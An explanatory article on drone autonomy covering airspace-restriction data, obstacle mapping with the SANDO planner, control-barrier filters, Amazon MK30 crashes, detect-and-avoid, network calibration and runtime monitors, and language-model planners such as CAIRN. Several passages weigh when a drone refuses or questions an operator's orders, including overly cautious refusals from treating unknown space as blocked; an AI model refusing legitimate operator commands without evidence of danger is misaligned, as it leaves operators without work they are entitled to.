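Old data can make a drone too strict or too lax. If a plant closes and the FAA cancels its restriction, a drone with last year's file will still avoid the site. Expiry dates help, but if the FAA renews a restriction and the drone deletes the old record without having received the renewal, it will treat restricted airspace as open. It would be safer for the drone to mark the record as out of date and ask the operator to check.

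Updates also depend on the operator. To get DJI's January 2025 change, operators had to connect the app to the internet and tap "Update", so two identical drones could fly from the same field on the same day under different rules.

Some temporary restrictions cover a single event, so a drone that updates its airspace data once a week could miss them completely. *Drone seizures and arrests for flying too close to World Cup events* (Skores, 2026) reports that a Texas man who was trying to film a church in Houston faced charges in 2026 for flying too close to a World Cup event.

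Some rules, such as "the shortest amount of time practicable", need judgement even when the data are perfect. The FAA considered a ban on hovering and landing inside the restricted areas, which software could have checked easily. It chose the looser wording partly so that a drone could pause for other air traffic. Software can time how long a drone spends over the plant, but it can't determine whether a two-minute pause was necessary. The FAA has also asked whether the wording leaves enough room for inspections and police investigations that require the drone to stay in the area.

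### A permission the drone has no record of

Suppose the missing-person search leads down the river to the chemical plant, and the FAA's proposal has become law. A police operator phones the site manager, then orders the drone to follow the bank across the plant's grounds. The drone has a record of the restriction but not of any permission, so its software blocks the route.

The flight is probably lawful. The proposal would let public agencies enter, and operators of sensitive government and police flights could notify the site manager verbally and send written notice within seven days. A lawful flight might therefore have no digital record for up to a week, so the drone can infer very little from the lack of one. The operator is responsible for giving notice and is in a much better position than the drone to judge whether they have done so.

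The drone could ask the operator to confirm the site and the name of the person they notified, then log the answer and continue. Wrongly accepting the operator's answer would let an identifiable police drone cross a plant without proper notice, while wrongly refusing would leave that stretch of river unsearched. The case for accepting the operator's word is weaker under a special restriction, because the police would need two approvals in advance and the drone could reasonably ask for proof.

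The permission only makes the flight legal. If the lidar detects a cable between two of the plant's buildings, the drone has as much reason to avoid it as it did without the permission.

### A restriction the operator has not seen

On Friday 16 October 2026, a drone restriction took effect within one nautical mile (1.85 km) of the entire US-Mexico border, from the ground up to 400 feet (Daleo, 2026, *Drone TFR Takes Effect for Entire U.S.-Mexico Border*). Drone flights there needed authorisation from US Customs and Border Protection.

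A surveyor might check the airspace on Thursday and arrive at the Rio Grande on Friday morning, unaware of the new restriction that the drone downloaded overnight. If the surveyor orders a take-off, the drone should stay on the ground and show them the notice, with its source and start time. Waiting takes a few minutes, but the surveyor could lose the drone by taking off, since federal agencies planned to shoot down unauthorised drones there.

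The surveyor may sincerely reply that they have permission. They may hold a pilot's certificate and a contract for the work, but neither is an authorisation from Customs and Border Protection. The drone should ask which agency gave the permission, when, and for what area. "I'm authorised" would not be enough here, although a similar answer was enough at the chemical plant, where the rule allowed verbal notice.

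The drone could also be wrong if, for example, a data supplier drew the boundary in the wrong place. The surveyor can check by looking up the official notice on a phone, without relying on the drone's copy of the airspace data. If the notice puts the site outside the restricted area, the surveyor has the better evidence, and the drone should accept the correction.

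## Avoiding obstacles and other aircraft

To avoid a cable like the one at the chemical plant, the drone has to detect it, place it on a map of its surroundings and plan a path that misses it.

A lidar fires laser pulses and times their reflections. A depth camera typically compares two views of a scene from slightly different positions, so it can work poorly in the dark or in front of a blank wall. Radar uses radio waves, which work in mist and darkness but give a coarser picture. Software turns the readings into a cloud of points, then divides the space around the drone into small cubes called voxels. A voxel that contains reflections counts as occupied, and the voxels a pulse crossed to reach it count as free. Voxels behind the reflection or outside the sensor's field of view stay unknown.

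Thin cables are hard to map this way. Suppose a lidar's scan lines are half a degree apart. At 20 m the lines are 17 cm apart, so one scan has about a 1 in 17 chance of hitting a horizontal cable 1 cm thick, if we treat the beams as thin lines. At 6 m the chance is about 1 in 5. When pulses pass above and below the cable, the software marks the voxels containing it as free, so the map can show empty space where there is a wire. More scans make a hit more likely, but the software then has to decide whether one reflection among many misses came from a wire or is noise.

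### What to do about unknown space

If the software treats unknown space as free, the drone will accept an order to fly behind a wall even though a crane may be standing there. If it treats that space as blocked instead, the drone will refuse some orders without any evidence of danger. A drone with only a forward-facing camera, for example, might refuse to descend at all, because the camera has never covered the air below.

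Kondo, Tordesillas and colleagues (2026), in *SANDO*, describe a planner from MIT that uses both rules at different stages. It treats unknown space as free when it searches for a rough route, so the drone can head towards places it hasn't observed, but as occupied when it works out the exact path. If the goal lies in unknown space, the planner picks a temporary goal on the near side of that space, and the sensors fill in the map as the drone approaches. If an operator ordered this drone to look behind a wall, it would fly towards the corner and continue once it had a view around it.

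When a drone refuses a command, it should tell the operator whether it has detected an obstacle or has no data. If it has no data about the space behind a wall, an operator standing there can supply the missing information. The operator has less basis for disputing an obstacle that the drone's lidar has detected.

### How SANDO allows for moving obstacles

SANDO's software first separates moving obstacles from fixed ones. It treats a voxel that stays occupied for long enough as part of a fixed object. If a voxel changes from free to occupied and has few fixed neighbours, the software labels it as moving. It then groups moving voxels into boxes and tracks each box with a Kalman filter, the same kind of filter that estimates the drone's own position.

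The tracker predicts where each obstacle is heading, and the planner uses the prediction to steer the rough route away from it. The safety calculation doesn't rely on this prediction. It assumes only that the obstacle has a maximum speed, and blocks everywhere the obstacle could have reached:

growth of the blocked region = maximum speed × time since the plan began

In the flight tests, Kondo and colleagues set the maximum at 0.6 metres per second. Their obstacles were about 0.3 m across, and they allowed 0.3 m for errors and 0.45 m for half the drone's width. Suppose the planner divides a path into five pieces of half a second each. For the first piece, it blocks everything within this distance of the obstacle's centre, measured along each axis:

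0.15 + 0.3 + 0.45 + (0.6 × 0.5) = 1.2 m

By the end of the fifth piece, 2.5 seconds into the plan, the distance has grown to 2.4 m. A drone can therefore fly closer to the obstacle if it passes early in the plan than if it passes late.

A simpler planner would block the full 2.4 m from the start. Kondo and colleagues tried this in simulation, and in their densest scenes the drone reached its goal in only 30% of runs, compared with 100% for SANDO. Both versions had the exact current position of every moving obstacle, so the extra failures came from the cautious calculation. When such a planner rejects an operator's order, it may only have failed to find a path that was safe in the worst case, so the operator can't conclude that the drone was about to hit something.

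### What SANDO guarantees

SANDO surrounds the rough route with convex regions that contain no blocked space, then fits a smooth curve through them. Each piece of the curve has four control points and stays within the shape they span, so if all four points lie inside one convex region, the whole piece does too. This guarantees that the path avoids blocked space at every moment. Many other planners check only sample points along the path and could miss a collision between them.

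The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- No obstacle exceeds the maximum speed.
- The error in each obstacle's estimated position stays within a set limit.
- The software never underestimates an obstacle's size.
- The drone follows its planned path exactly.
- Any moving obstacle that the software isn't tracking is in unknown space.

A camera or lidar often captures only one side of an object, so the software can badly underestimate the length of a truck seen end-on. The speed limit is also restrictive, because people commonly walk at about 1.4 metres per second, more than twice the maximum in the flight tests. Raising the limit to 1.4 metres per second would increase the blocked distance at 2.5 seconds from 2.4 m to 4.4 m, so the drone would find fewer paths.

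The guarantee also ends with the current plan. SANDO normally replans many times a second. If it can't find a new path, it follows the old one to its end and hovers there. An obstacle can arrive after that, so hovering isn't necessarily safe.

### How SANDO performed

In simulation, Kondo and colleagues flew a drone about 100 m through scenes with 50, 100 or 200 obstacles, roughly two-thirds of them moving. When given the true positions of the moving obstacles, SANDO succeeded in all ten runs at each level. With only a simulated forward-facing depth camera, its success rate in the same scenes fell to 80%, 60% and 40%, respectively, mainly because the software detected moving obstacles too late. Ten runs per level is a small sample, but the drop is large.

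This can happen because of the last assumption in the list. The calculation covers moving obstacles that the software is tracking or that are hidden in unknown space. If an obstacle is already on the map but the software hasn't yet labelled it as moving, the planner doesn't allow for its movement.

The real drone made 18 flights without a collision. Six were among fixed obstacles, at speed limits from 1 to 6 metres per second. The other twelve involved either five foam obstacles on wheels or one moving obstacle, which in one case was a person walking at random. In one flight, the software began tracking an obstacle only 1.2 seconds before the drone's closest approach to it. Over the next 2.5 seconds, 78% of attempts to replan failed, and the drone kept following earlier plans.

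Where a motion-capture system could check the tracking, the error in obstacle position averaged about 0.3 m, and 0.43 m for the walking person. These errors used up or exceeded the 0.3 m allowance, before counting any error from the drone straying from its planned path. Kondo and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee therefore doesn't strictly hold on the real aircraft. The flights are encouraging evidence that the method works at low speeds, but they don't show that a collision is impossible.

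### A filter that changes commands

A control-barrier filter takes a command, including one from the operator, and changes it only as much as safety requires, rather than planning a whole path. A designer could use it as a safety supervisor. Kondo and colleagues note that such methods give rigorous guarantees but can need a lot of computation in cluttered spaces. The calculation is short with a single cable.

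Let h be the drone's distance from the cable beyond a safety margin. The filter requires

dh/dt + a·h ≥ 0

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and a is a constant the designer chooses. The rule lets the drone approach quickly when it is far away but makes it slow down as h shrinks. If the drone obeys the rule exactly, h never falls faster than exponential decay, so it never reaches zero.

On the river search, suppose the drone is 6 m from the cable, the margin is 2 m and a is 0.5 per second. Then h is 4 m. If the drone approaches at speed v, dh/dt is −v, and the rule becomes

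−v + (0.5 × 4) ≥ 0, so v ≤ 2 m/s

If the operator asks for 5 m/s straight towards the cable, the filter cuts it to 2 m/s. The limit falls to 1 m/s when the drone is 4 m from the cable and to zero at 2 m. The filter would have allowed the full 5 m/s at 12 m or more from the cable.

The filter limits only the part of the motion that brings the drone closer to the cable. Suppose the operator orders 5 m/s at 60 degrees to the direct line to the cable. The filter cuts the approach speed from 2.5 m/s to 2 m/s and leaves the sideways speed at 4.3 m/s. If a gust pushes the drone to 1.5 m from the cable, h becomes −0.5 m, and the rule makes the drone back away at at least 0.25 m/s, even if the operator has ordered it to hover.

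The filter would help with the operator's order to look at the scrap of colour on the bank, where the lidar has detected a line that may be a cable. The drone can start its approach at 2 m/s and be about 3.5 m from the line after two seconds, with more lidar readings by then. The operator gets a closer look without first having to convince the drone that the line isn't a cable. But if the scrap is less than 2 m from the line, the drone will stop before reaching the scrap.

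This version of the filter assumes that the drone can change speed instantly. Suppose it is flying at 5 m/s when it first detects the cable 6 m away. With the half-second reaction time and the braking rate of 4 m/s² from the geofence example, it covers 2.5 m before it starts to brake and 3.1 m while braking. It stops 0.4 m from the cable, much closer than the margin allows. A better filter would include braking distance in h and start slowing the drone earlier, but it could do so only if the sensors detected the cable earlier.

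If the drone doesn't detect the cable, the filter can't calculate h for it and passes the 5 m/s command through unchanged. The drone hits the cable 1.2 seconds later.

### Amazon's cable strikes

On 18 November 2025, an Amazon MK30 delivery drone clipped a thin overhead internet cable in Waco, Texas, after a delivery, according to Reuters' *FAA probes Amazon after delivery drone snaps internet cable in Texas* (2025). On 20 November 2026, another MK30 hit a fibre-optic cable in Huntington Woods, Michigan, as it climbed away from a delivery. A resident said the cable knocked off a propeller, according to Gil's *Amazon’s Seven-Minute Shampoo Drone Delivery Ends in a Federal Investigation* (2026). The drone came down on a neighbour's garage and became tangled in power lines, but nobody was hurt.

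The FAA and NTSB are investigating the Michigan crash, according to Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans*. The sensors may have missed the cable, in which case the drone needs better sensing or a record of where cables run. Or they may have detected it too late for the drone to stop, and the drone may only need to climb more slowly.

Gil reports that Amazon calls such incidents extremely rare and says it makes nearly 6,000 flights a day. Two strikes a year apart are consistent with that. But an operator still has good reason to worry about a wire in a back garden, even if the drone's map shows no obstacle there.

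### The crane in Arizona

Two Amazon MK30 drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, on 1 October 2025, although a crane is much easier to detect than a cable. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website, republishes the NTSB's factual report on the first drone, which describes what happened before the collision. *Amazon MK30, N791PA, and Amazon MK30, N579PA* (2025) contains the investigators' account of the second.

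| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | The mobile crane arrives at the site |
| About 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from rooftops and finds no obstruction |
| 07:30 to 08:00 | Workers erect the crane |
| 09:49 | The first drone hits the crane |
| 09:56 | The second drone leaves Amazon's delivery centre |
| 09:58 | The second drone hits the crane |

Amazon's crews scanned for obstacles twice a day. The morning scan was correct when the crew made it but out of date about an hour later, and the next scan wasn't due until around midday. Until then, the drones' own sensors were the main protection against anything new on the route.

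Amazon relied heavily on those sensors. Flying's *Amazon Prime Air Secures Key FAA Drone Delivery Approval* describes how the company's onboard detect-and-avoid system took over most of the work of human observers. The FAA's *Estimated Noise Levels for Amazon Prime Air MK30 Drone* (September 2025) includes a description of the MK30 as "independently safe".

The heights in the NTSB's account don't quite agree. The planned route and the first drone's last recorded height were both about 200 feet above the ground. The crane operator estimated that the crane was extended to 197 feet and that the drones hit it between 150 and 165 feet up. If the operator was right, the first drone was at least 35 feet below its last recorded height when it hit the crane. Its data stopped about 150 feet west of the crane, so they can't show whether it descended at the last moment or its recorded height had been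 wrong all along. The factual report doesn't give a probable cause.

DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025) suggests that either the drones' autonomous systems failed or the preflight planning had gaps. Both seem to have happened, since a scan after 08:00 would probably have found the crane, and a working detect-and-avoid system should have kept the drones away from it.

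The second collision was easier to prevent. Amazon's second drone left more than seven minutes after the first hit the crane, even though the crane operator had felt the impact and stopped work to examine the damage. A rule that holds all flights on a route when a drone fails to report could have prevented theAI second collision without a better sensor. Amazon planned to resume deliveries two days after the crashes, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Resume Drone Deliveries Near Phoenix After Crashes* (2025).

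### Detecting and avoiding other aircraft

SANDO's method doesn't scale to aircraft. A helicopter flying at 60 metres per second covers 150 metres in 2.5 seconds, so a planner that blocked everywhere the helicopter could reach would leave the drone nowhere to go. Detect-and-avoid systems instead try to detect aircraft much further away and predict where they are likely to fly.

ACAS sXu is a collision-avoidance system for small drones. It belongs to the ACAS X family, which the FAA developed to succeed the system that airliners carry. It can combine ADS-B broadcasts with data from onboard sensors, ground radar and other drones to estimate where each nearby aircraft is and how it is moving.

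Engineers do most of the calculation before the flight. They model a very large number of possible encounters and assign a high penalty to a near collision and a lower one to an unnecessary manoeuvre. Then they work backwards from the possible outcomes to find the expected penalty for each action in each situation, and store the results in tables. During the flight, the software looks up these penalties, weights them by how likely each possible position and speed is, and picks the action with the lowest expected penalty, which might be to climb, descend, turn or carry on.

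Suppose, for example, that a near collision carries a penalty of 10,000 points and a turn carries a penalty of 5. If staying on course has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a near collision, its expected penalty is 10 points. If turning reduces that chance to 1 in 100,000, its expected penalty is 5.1 points (5 for the turn and 0.1 for the remaining risk), so the drone turns. If the chance from staying on course were only 1 in 10,000, the expected penalty would be 1 point and the drone would not turn.

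In the first case, an operator who overrode the turn would avoid a near collision 999 times in 1,000. They could easily come to regard such warnings as false alarms, even though the turn was the right choice each time. (On airliners, a collision advisory can also contradict an air traffic controller.)

The tables can't help with an aircraft that none of the data sources has detected. Amazon tested its own system by flying airplanes and helicopters toward its drones at different angles, heights and speeds, according to Chain Store Age's *Amazon resumes drone deliveries*. Such tests can measure how well a drone detects an aircraft within range of its sensors, but not how it will respond to one hidden behind a hill.

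### Aircraft that broadcast no position

Some crewed aircraft don't broadcast their position, and US regulators, pilots and drone companies disagree about who should have to avoid them. The FAA's proposed Part 108 rule would generally give drones right of way over these aircraft. The drone would still have to yield to aircraft taking off or landing at an airport or heliport. It would also have to yield in the busier controlled airspace around many airports (Classes B and C) and over the most densely populated areas, and in both it would need to be able to detect aircraft that don't broadcast. That detection requirement wouldn't apply at every small airfield.

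More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments on the proposal discussed right of way. Many commenters doubted that crewed aircraft could yield to drones in practice, or warned that rules that vary by location would confuse people. Others objected to the detection requirement, arguing that the technology was too expensive and its safety benefit was unproven.

Many commenters wanted more crewed aircraft to carry ADS-B or another electronic conspicuity device, which broadcasts the aircraft's position. Some called a mandate at low altitude the only workable answer, and many were interested in cheaper portable devices. A smaller group replied that drone companies should bear more of the cost, since they are the newcomers.

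The objection about yielding is strong because a pilot can't give way to a drone they haven't seen, and a small drone is very hard to see from a moving cockpit. If the drone can't detect the aircraft either, right of way does little to prevent a collision, though it settles who was at fault afterward. Cheap broadcasting devices look like the most practical solution, because one device makes an aircraft detectable to every drone with a suitable receiver. But the devices can fail, and a pilot who doesn't know theirs is broken might wrongly assume that drones will keep clear. In January 2026 the FAA asked whether devices should warn the pilot when they stop working.

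The dispute was still open in early December 2026. Ryan notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had by then reported gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

### The helicopter the drone hasn't detected

The drone searching the river has its camera on a possible person in the water when the operator orders it away from an approaching helicopter. Each of its sensors could miss the helicopter for a different reason. The camera is pointing down. A lidar with a range of 100 metres would give less than two seconds' warning of a helicopter flying at 60 metres per second. The ADS-B receiver works only if the helicopter is broadcasting and the signal has a fairly clear path, which a ridge or a bend in a steep valley can block.

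So the drone's failure to detect a helicopter is weak evidence that there isn't one. Suppose that operators' warnings of this kind are right 80% of the time, and that the receiver would by now have picked up 60% of approaching helicopters. If it has picked up nothing, the chance that a helicopter is coming is

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2) = 0.62

The receiver would pick up only one in ten helicopters behind a ridge, so if the helicopter would still be behind one, the chance is 78%, almost the same as before the drone checked.

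The proposed right-of-way rule wouldn't give the drone a good reason to stay either, because having right of way wouldn't make the helicopter's crew any safer. Since a river bank is not a heliport, the drone might have right of way if the flight came under Part 108 and the helicopter wasn't broadcasting its position.

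## What the drone has learned before the flight

When the drone's lidar detected a thin line near the river bank, it measured only a row of distances. A network that engineers had trained on examples before the flight labeled the line "cable". Prior knowledge can also come from a stored map, like the one that shows a mast at the next bend, or from a record of earlier flights. Some newer drones also use a language model, which adds general knowledge from its training text. Any of these sources can be wrong even when every sensor is working properly.

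### Trained networks

A perception network takes in sensor data, such as a camera image, and outputs labels with scores, while a control network outputs motion commands directly. Engineers often train control networks in simulation, where a crash does no damage. The network may fly the drone badly if the real obstacles, light or aircraft differ from the simulated ones.

Some networks still work despite large differences between training and flight. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one that was trained on a simulated 0.7 kg drone and then steered a real drone of over 7 kg around obstacles, even with a poor position estimate. In *Vision-based Navigation of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Orchards* (2025), researchers trained a controller on six rows of trees, with a person intervening when necessary. After three rounds of training,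 it flew a drone along two new rows with very little help, though this was a fairly mild test because the new rows were also rows of trees.

*ClearNav* (2026) describes a real flight in which a baseline network drifted towards a net beside the course and crashed into it. The paper's improved training method, which includes an extra term for closeness to obstacles, helped only with layouts, obstacle densities and speeds that the network had not met in training. The extra term made no measurable difference on familiar scenes, so a developer who tested only on those would have had no reason to prefer the better network.

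Learned controllers can also get stuck at large obstacles, as *AirDreamer* (2026) points out. If the goal lies behind a C-shaped wall, a network that reacts only to the current image may fly into the C and stay there, because every way out begins by moving away from the goal. *AirDreamer* adds a learned model of the surroundings, and a real drone using it escaped from such an obstacle. An operator with a map can see the way round at once, so the drone should give a lot of weight to an order to back out.

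### Calibration

A network's confidence scores are useful only if they match how often it is right. If a network is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 objects it labels "cable" with 80% confidence will be cables. A network that is right about only 60 of them is overconfident.

Predictions need to be calibrated, but they also need to be sharp, meaning that their stated uncertainty is small. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, give the example of a forecaster who predicts the same chance of rain every day. If that chance equals the yearly average, the forecasts are calibrated, but they don't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella.

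Valentin and colleagues trained a network to find the four corners of a runway in images from a landing aircraft and to give a standard deviation for each position. On images similar to its training data, the typical standard deviation was about one pixel. The network was slightly overconfident, and its standard deviations needed to be about 20% larger. As a result, a range that it gave as 95% certain would have contained the true position only about 90% of the time.

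The network can be badly wrong on unfamiliar images even when its estimated uncertainty is small. Valentin and colleagues therefore added a check based on geometry. Their software finds the aircraft position that best fits the four runway corners, then calculates where the corners should appear from there. In one case the network had placed the far end of the runway 184 m too close. No aircraft position fitted those corners, so the check rejected them. The check can't catch an error that shifts all the corners consistently, because some wrong position will then fit. A drone could use the same check on a landing pad with known markings, but not on a river bank, which has no known shape.

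### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Software can also try to detect when a network is out of its depth. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three monitors on another runway detector:

- An operating-conditions monitor checks that the aircraft's position and attitude are within the range the designers specified.
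- An appearance monitor compares the image's brightness, saturation and amount of detail with those of the training images.
- An internal monitor compares values inside the network with those it produced when it was right.

On 2,212 synthetic images, the network was wrong about 20% of the time. The percentages below follow from the results of Dario and colleagues.

| Monitor | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Error rate in what remains |
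|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Appearance | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Internal | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

The appearance monitor rejected right answers almost as often as wrong ones, because the network can get unusual images right and ordinary ones wrong. With all three monitors running, the system discarded 41% of its images, but the error rate among the rest fell by only 2.5 percentage points.

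The appearance monitor was more useful on badly damaged images. With heavy artificial noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images, and the monitor rejected every image. But in thick artificial fog the network was still right on 71%, and the monitor rejected nearly all of those too. A drone searching the river in mist might therefore stop using a camera network that still works.

*InFeR* (2025) builds the check into the navigation network and also marks which part of the image is unfamiliar. It did better than several standard methods at both. An operator could use the marking to see whether the unfamiliar part was an obstacle or a patch of glare.

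### Erratic steering as a warning sign

A drone's behaviour can reveal uncertainty even when its software reports none. Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, using more than 5,000 flights of PX4 and its obstacle-avoidance module in the Gazebo simulator. Each mission had two boxes as obstacles, and a search program repeatedly changed only one of them, for example by moving it, to make the missions difficult.

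Uncertainty was measured from inconsistent steering commands, mainly changes in heading. The simulated drone had a single forward-facing camera and had to turn to look around, so repeated turning suggested that the software couldn't settle on a route.

Three of the researchers labelled 731 flights by hand. They called a flight unsafe if the drone came within 1 m of an obstacle, or took a risky path between 1 and 3 m away. The flights came from two sets, and the first had more varied obstacles.

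| | First set (189 flights) | Second set (542 flights) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe flights that showed uncertainty | 16 of 25 (64%) | 123 of 138 (89%) |
| Uncertain flights that were unsafe | 16 of 32 (50%) | 123 of 166 (74%) |
| Other flights that were unsafe | 9 of 157 (6%) | 15 of 376 (4%) |

So erratic steering was a strong warning sign, but 24 flights became unsafe without it.

Khatiri and colleagues then built an automatic detector. They trained a network to reproduce five-second stretches of heading commands from flights well clear of obstacles. A poor reproduction meant the steering was unusual. The detector matched the human labels for uncertainty well, finding 84% of uncertain flights in the first set and 93% in the second. It was worse at predicting danger, as only 43% of the flights it flagged in the first set and 74% in the second were unsafe. The first alarm came 42 to 50 seconds,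 on average, before the drone got within 1 m of an obstacle, which would give an operator time to look.

These figures come from flights the researchers deliberately made difficult. In the second set, the detector flagged about 10% of the safe flights. If it did the same in everyday use, where perhaps one flight in 1,000 is unsafe, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct. Easier flights would probably cause fewer false alarms, but the study can't show how many fewer. Its simulated flights also had no wind or moving obstacles.

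### Stored maps

The planner represents a stored map as blocked or free space. How far to trust the map depends on its age and on how quickly the things it shows change. If 3% of radio masts come down each year, a two-year-old record of a mast would still be right about 94% of the time. A record that a building site has no crane can be wrong within the hour, as it was in Tolleson.

A blank area on a map is weaker evidence than a symbol, because someone once recorded the mast at the bend, but a blank area may mean either that a surveyor found nothing or that nobody looked. If the map stores the date and source of each entry, the drone can show the operator the evidence behind its objection, and the operator can say what has changed since.

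### Records of earlier flights

A designer may let a drone prefer a route because many earlier flights there were uneventful. Such a record says surprisingly little about rare accidents. Suppose every flight has the same chance p of an accident, independently of the others. The chance of n flights without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest accident rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5%:

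(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n as the 95% upper bound on the accident rate after n accident-free flights, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 flights without an accident, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or one in 333. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes 3 million accident-free flights, which would take about 500 days at the nearly 6,000 flights a day that Amazon reports.

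Only flights that encounter a hazard show how well the drone handles it. If a wire lies near the path on 1% of flights, 3,000 flights without an accident include about 30 encounters with a wire. The chance of hitting the wire in such an encounter could still be about 10%.

The same bound applies to tests of software. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, report 110 simulated trials in which someone ordered a language model to fly a drone far outside its geofence. No drone left the permitted zone, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 2.7%. The bound for the geofence alone is higher, because in some trials the model refused the order and the fence was not tested. If only 70 trials had tested the fence, its bound would be 4.3%.

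A software update can make the earlier record irrelevant, since the old flights tested different software. The MK30 crashes in Oregon followed such an update. Similarly, an operator who has flown a valley 200 times without trouble can rule out an accident rate much above 1.5%, but only if nobody has strung a new wire across it since.

### Language models as planners

A language model can supply knowledge that nobody wrote into the drone's software, for example that a lost child often stays near the place where someone last saw them. But this knowledge is general and stops at the end of the model's training, so other software has to supply information about last week's flood or the drone's battery.

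Designers connect these models to drones in different ways. In *PEACE* (2026), the model writes one complete mission plan, which a separate program checks and carries out. Ramos Silva and Burke let the model issue commands one at a time and read the drone's telemetry between commands. Eight of the eleven models they tested completed at least 90% of their runs on six simulated missions, such as flying a square.

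A longer survey went worse, with six of nine attempts failing when a model supervised it, although a fixed script had flown the same mission successfully. Ramos Silva and Burke traced the difference to how the system kept track of the mission. The starting point, the legs and the condition for finishing were stored only in the model's context window (the text it can use at one time). The drone's server also reported on single legs in words that suggested the whole mission, and the models acted on those reports. The interface was therefore partly at fault, and the same reports might have misled a better model too.

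Test results vary greatly with the task. In *Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents*, Navaratnarajah, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on simulated missions such as reading a car's licence plate. The models had only camera images and a list of past actions. The best one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded 34.8% of the time, compared with 84.4% for people. Larger models generally did better, and companies have since released stronger ones, so the best models would probably score higher now.

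In that test, Gemini Robotics 1.6 succeeded 32.2% of the time, almost as often as the winner, Gemini 3.1 Pro. But it collided on 0.1% of its steps, compared with 4.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so choosing a model by success rate alone would favour the one that hit things far more often.

In *α³-Bench* (2026), by contrast, several models had a success rate of 100%. Ramos Silva and Burke note that this benchmark scores a model's output or planning inside its own simulator, without sending commands to autopilot software. A perfect score doesn't show that the drone would complete the flight. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) tested whether models could fly several simulated drones into formation. The best model succeeded in six runs out of ten, and two models never succeeded. Their drones rarely collided, and most of their failures came from planning errors or missing steps such as landing.

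### How CAIRN interprets a clue

Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms*, give the language model a narrower job. Their system, CAIRN, uses it to interpret clues during a search. If a drone looking for a missing girl finds a red hat in a lake, CAIRN goes through ten stages:

1. A vision network detects the object and scores its label.
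2. A model that can read images describes it.
3. The language model rates how relevant the hat is to the missing girl.
4. It works out what the hat implies, such as a need to search the shore.
5. It chooses a search strategy and ranks the tasks.
6. Separate model-based advisers list safety, legal and ethical concerns.
7. The system determines whether a person needs to approve the plan.
8. If so, the operator approves, changes or rejects it.
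9. The software updates its belief in each search strategy.
10. The planners assign drones to the tasks.

The language model's ratings can be inconsistent. Cleland-Huang and colleagues showed a model a picture of a damaged blue and black bicycle among rocks, and it rated the bicycle a strong sign that a lost cyclist had been there. They then told it that the cyclist was riding a red bike and asked twice, using the same picture and question, whether the bicycle in the picture was relevant. One answer was that it was relevant despite the difference, and the other was that it didn't match.

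A drone that asks its language model a question only once can't detect inconsistent answers. Asking several times would expose them, but it takes longer, and the model can also repeat the same mistake. In the CAIRN simulation, each language-model stage took 30 to 45 seconds, so stages 3 to 7 alone would take two and a half to four minutes. A person in a river flowing at 1 metre per second could drift 150 metres or more in that time.

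### Updating a belief

CAIRN gives each search strategy a probability, and a clue raises the probability of the strategy it supports. The clue's strength depends on its relevance, confidence that the vision software identified the object correctly, and confidence in the interpretation. CAIRN converts the language model's ratings of "high", "medium" and "low" into 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1.

Suppose the hat has a relevance of 0.8, a vision confidence of 0.8 and an interpretation confidence of 0.4. With equal weights, the two confidences average 0.6, and

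strength = (0.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.7

If the belief in searching the waterways was 0.30, the software multiplies it by 1 + 0.7, then rescales all the beliefs so that they add up to 1:

(1.7 × 0.30) / (1.7 × 0.30 + 0.70) = 0.51 / 1.21 ≈ 0.42

An inconsistent rating changes the result. If the model had rated the same hat's relevance as low, the strength would have been 0.35 and the belief would have risen only to 0.37. Counting a clue twice causes a larger error, because the belief rises to 0.55 if two drones report the same hat and the software treats it as two hats.

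If the drones have searched 60% of a strategy's area without success, CAIRN can reduce its belief in that strategy by 60% and then rescale. This lowers a belief of 0.30 to about 0.15.

The developers estimated most of the numbers behind these updates themselves, and they had tested CAIRN only in simulation. So a belief of 0.42 is useful for ranking strategies, but nobody has shown that strategies with that score succeed 42% of the time.

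CAIRN also uses the beliefs to determine when a drone may change strategy on its own. It uses entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, to measure how evenly the beliefs are spread across the strategies. In one example, searching the region around the girl's last known position has a belief of 0.65 and the entropy is 1.6 bits, so the drone needs permission to switch away from that search. In another, four strategies have beliefs between 0.21 and 0.23, and the entropy is 2.3 bits, close to the maximum for five strategies. The drone may switch among those four and only has to notify the operator.

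The drone therefore has more freedom when the software is less certain. That is reasonable if the strategies are about equally good, because switching between them then makes little difference. But the software's beliefs may also be evenly split because it has misinterpreted the clues, which is when the operator's knowledge would help most.

### Adding the operator's knowledge

CAIRN's operator can adjust one belief, in the same way a clue does, or reset all the beliefs. Suppose the belief in region search is 0.65 and the belief in waterways search is 0.12 when a witness tells the operator that the girl was walking towards the lake. If the operator enters this as evidence with a strength of 0.7, waterways search rises to 0.19 and region search falls to 0.60, so the drones keep searching the region. The operator would have to enter the same report four times before waterways search became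 the highest, even though repeating it adds no new information.

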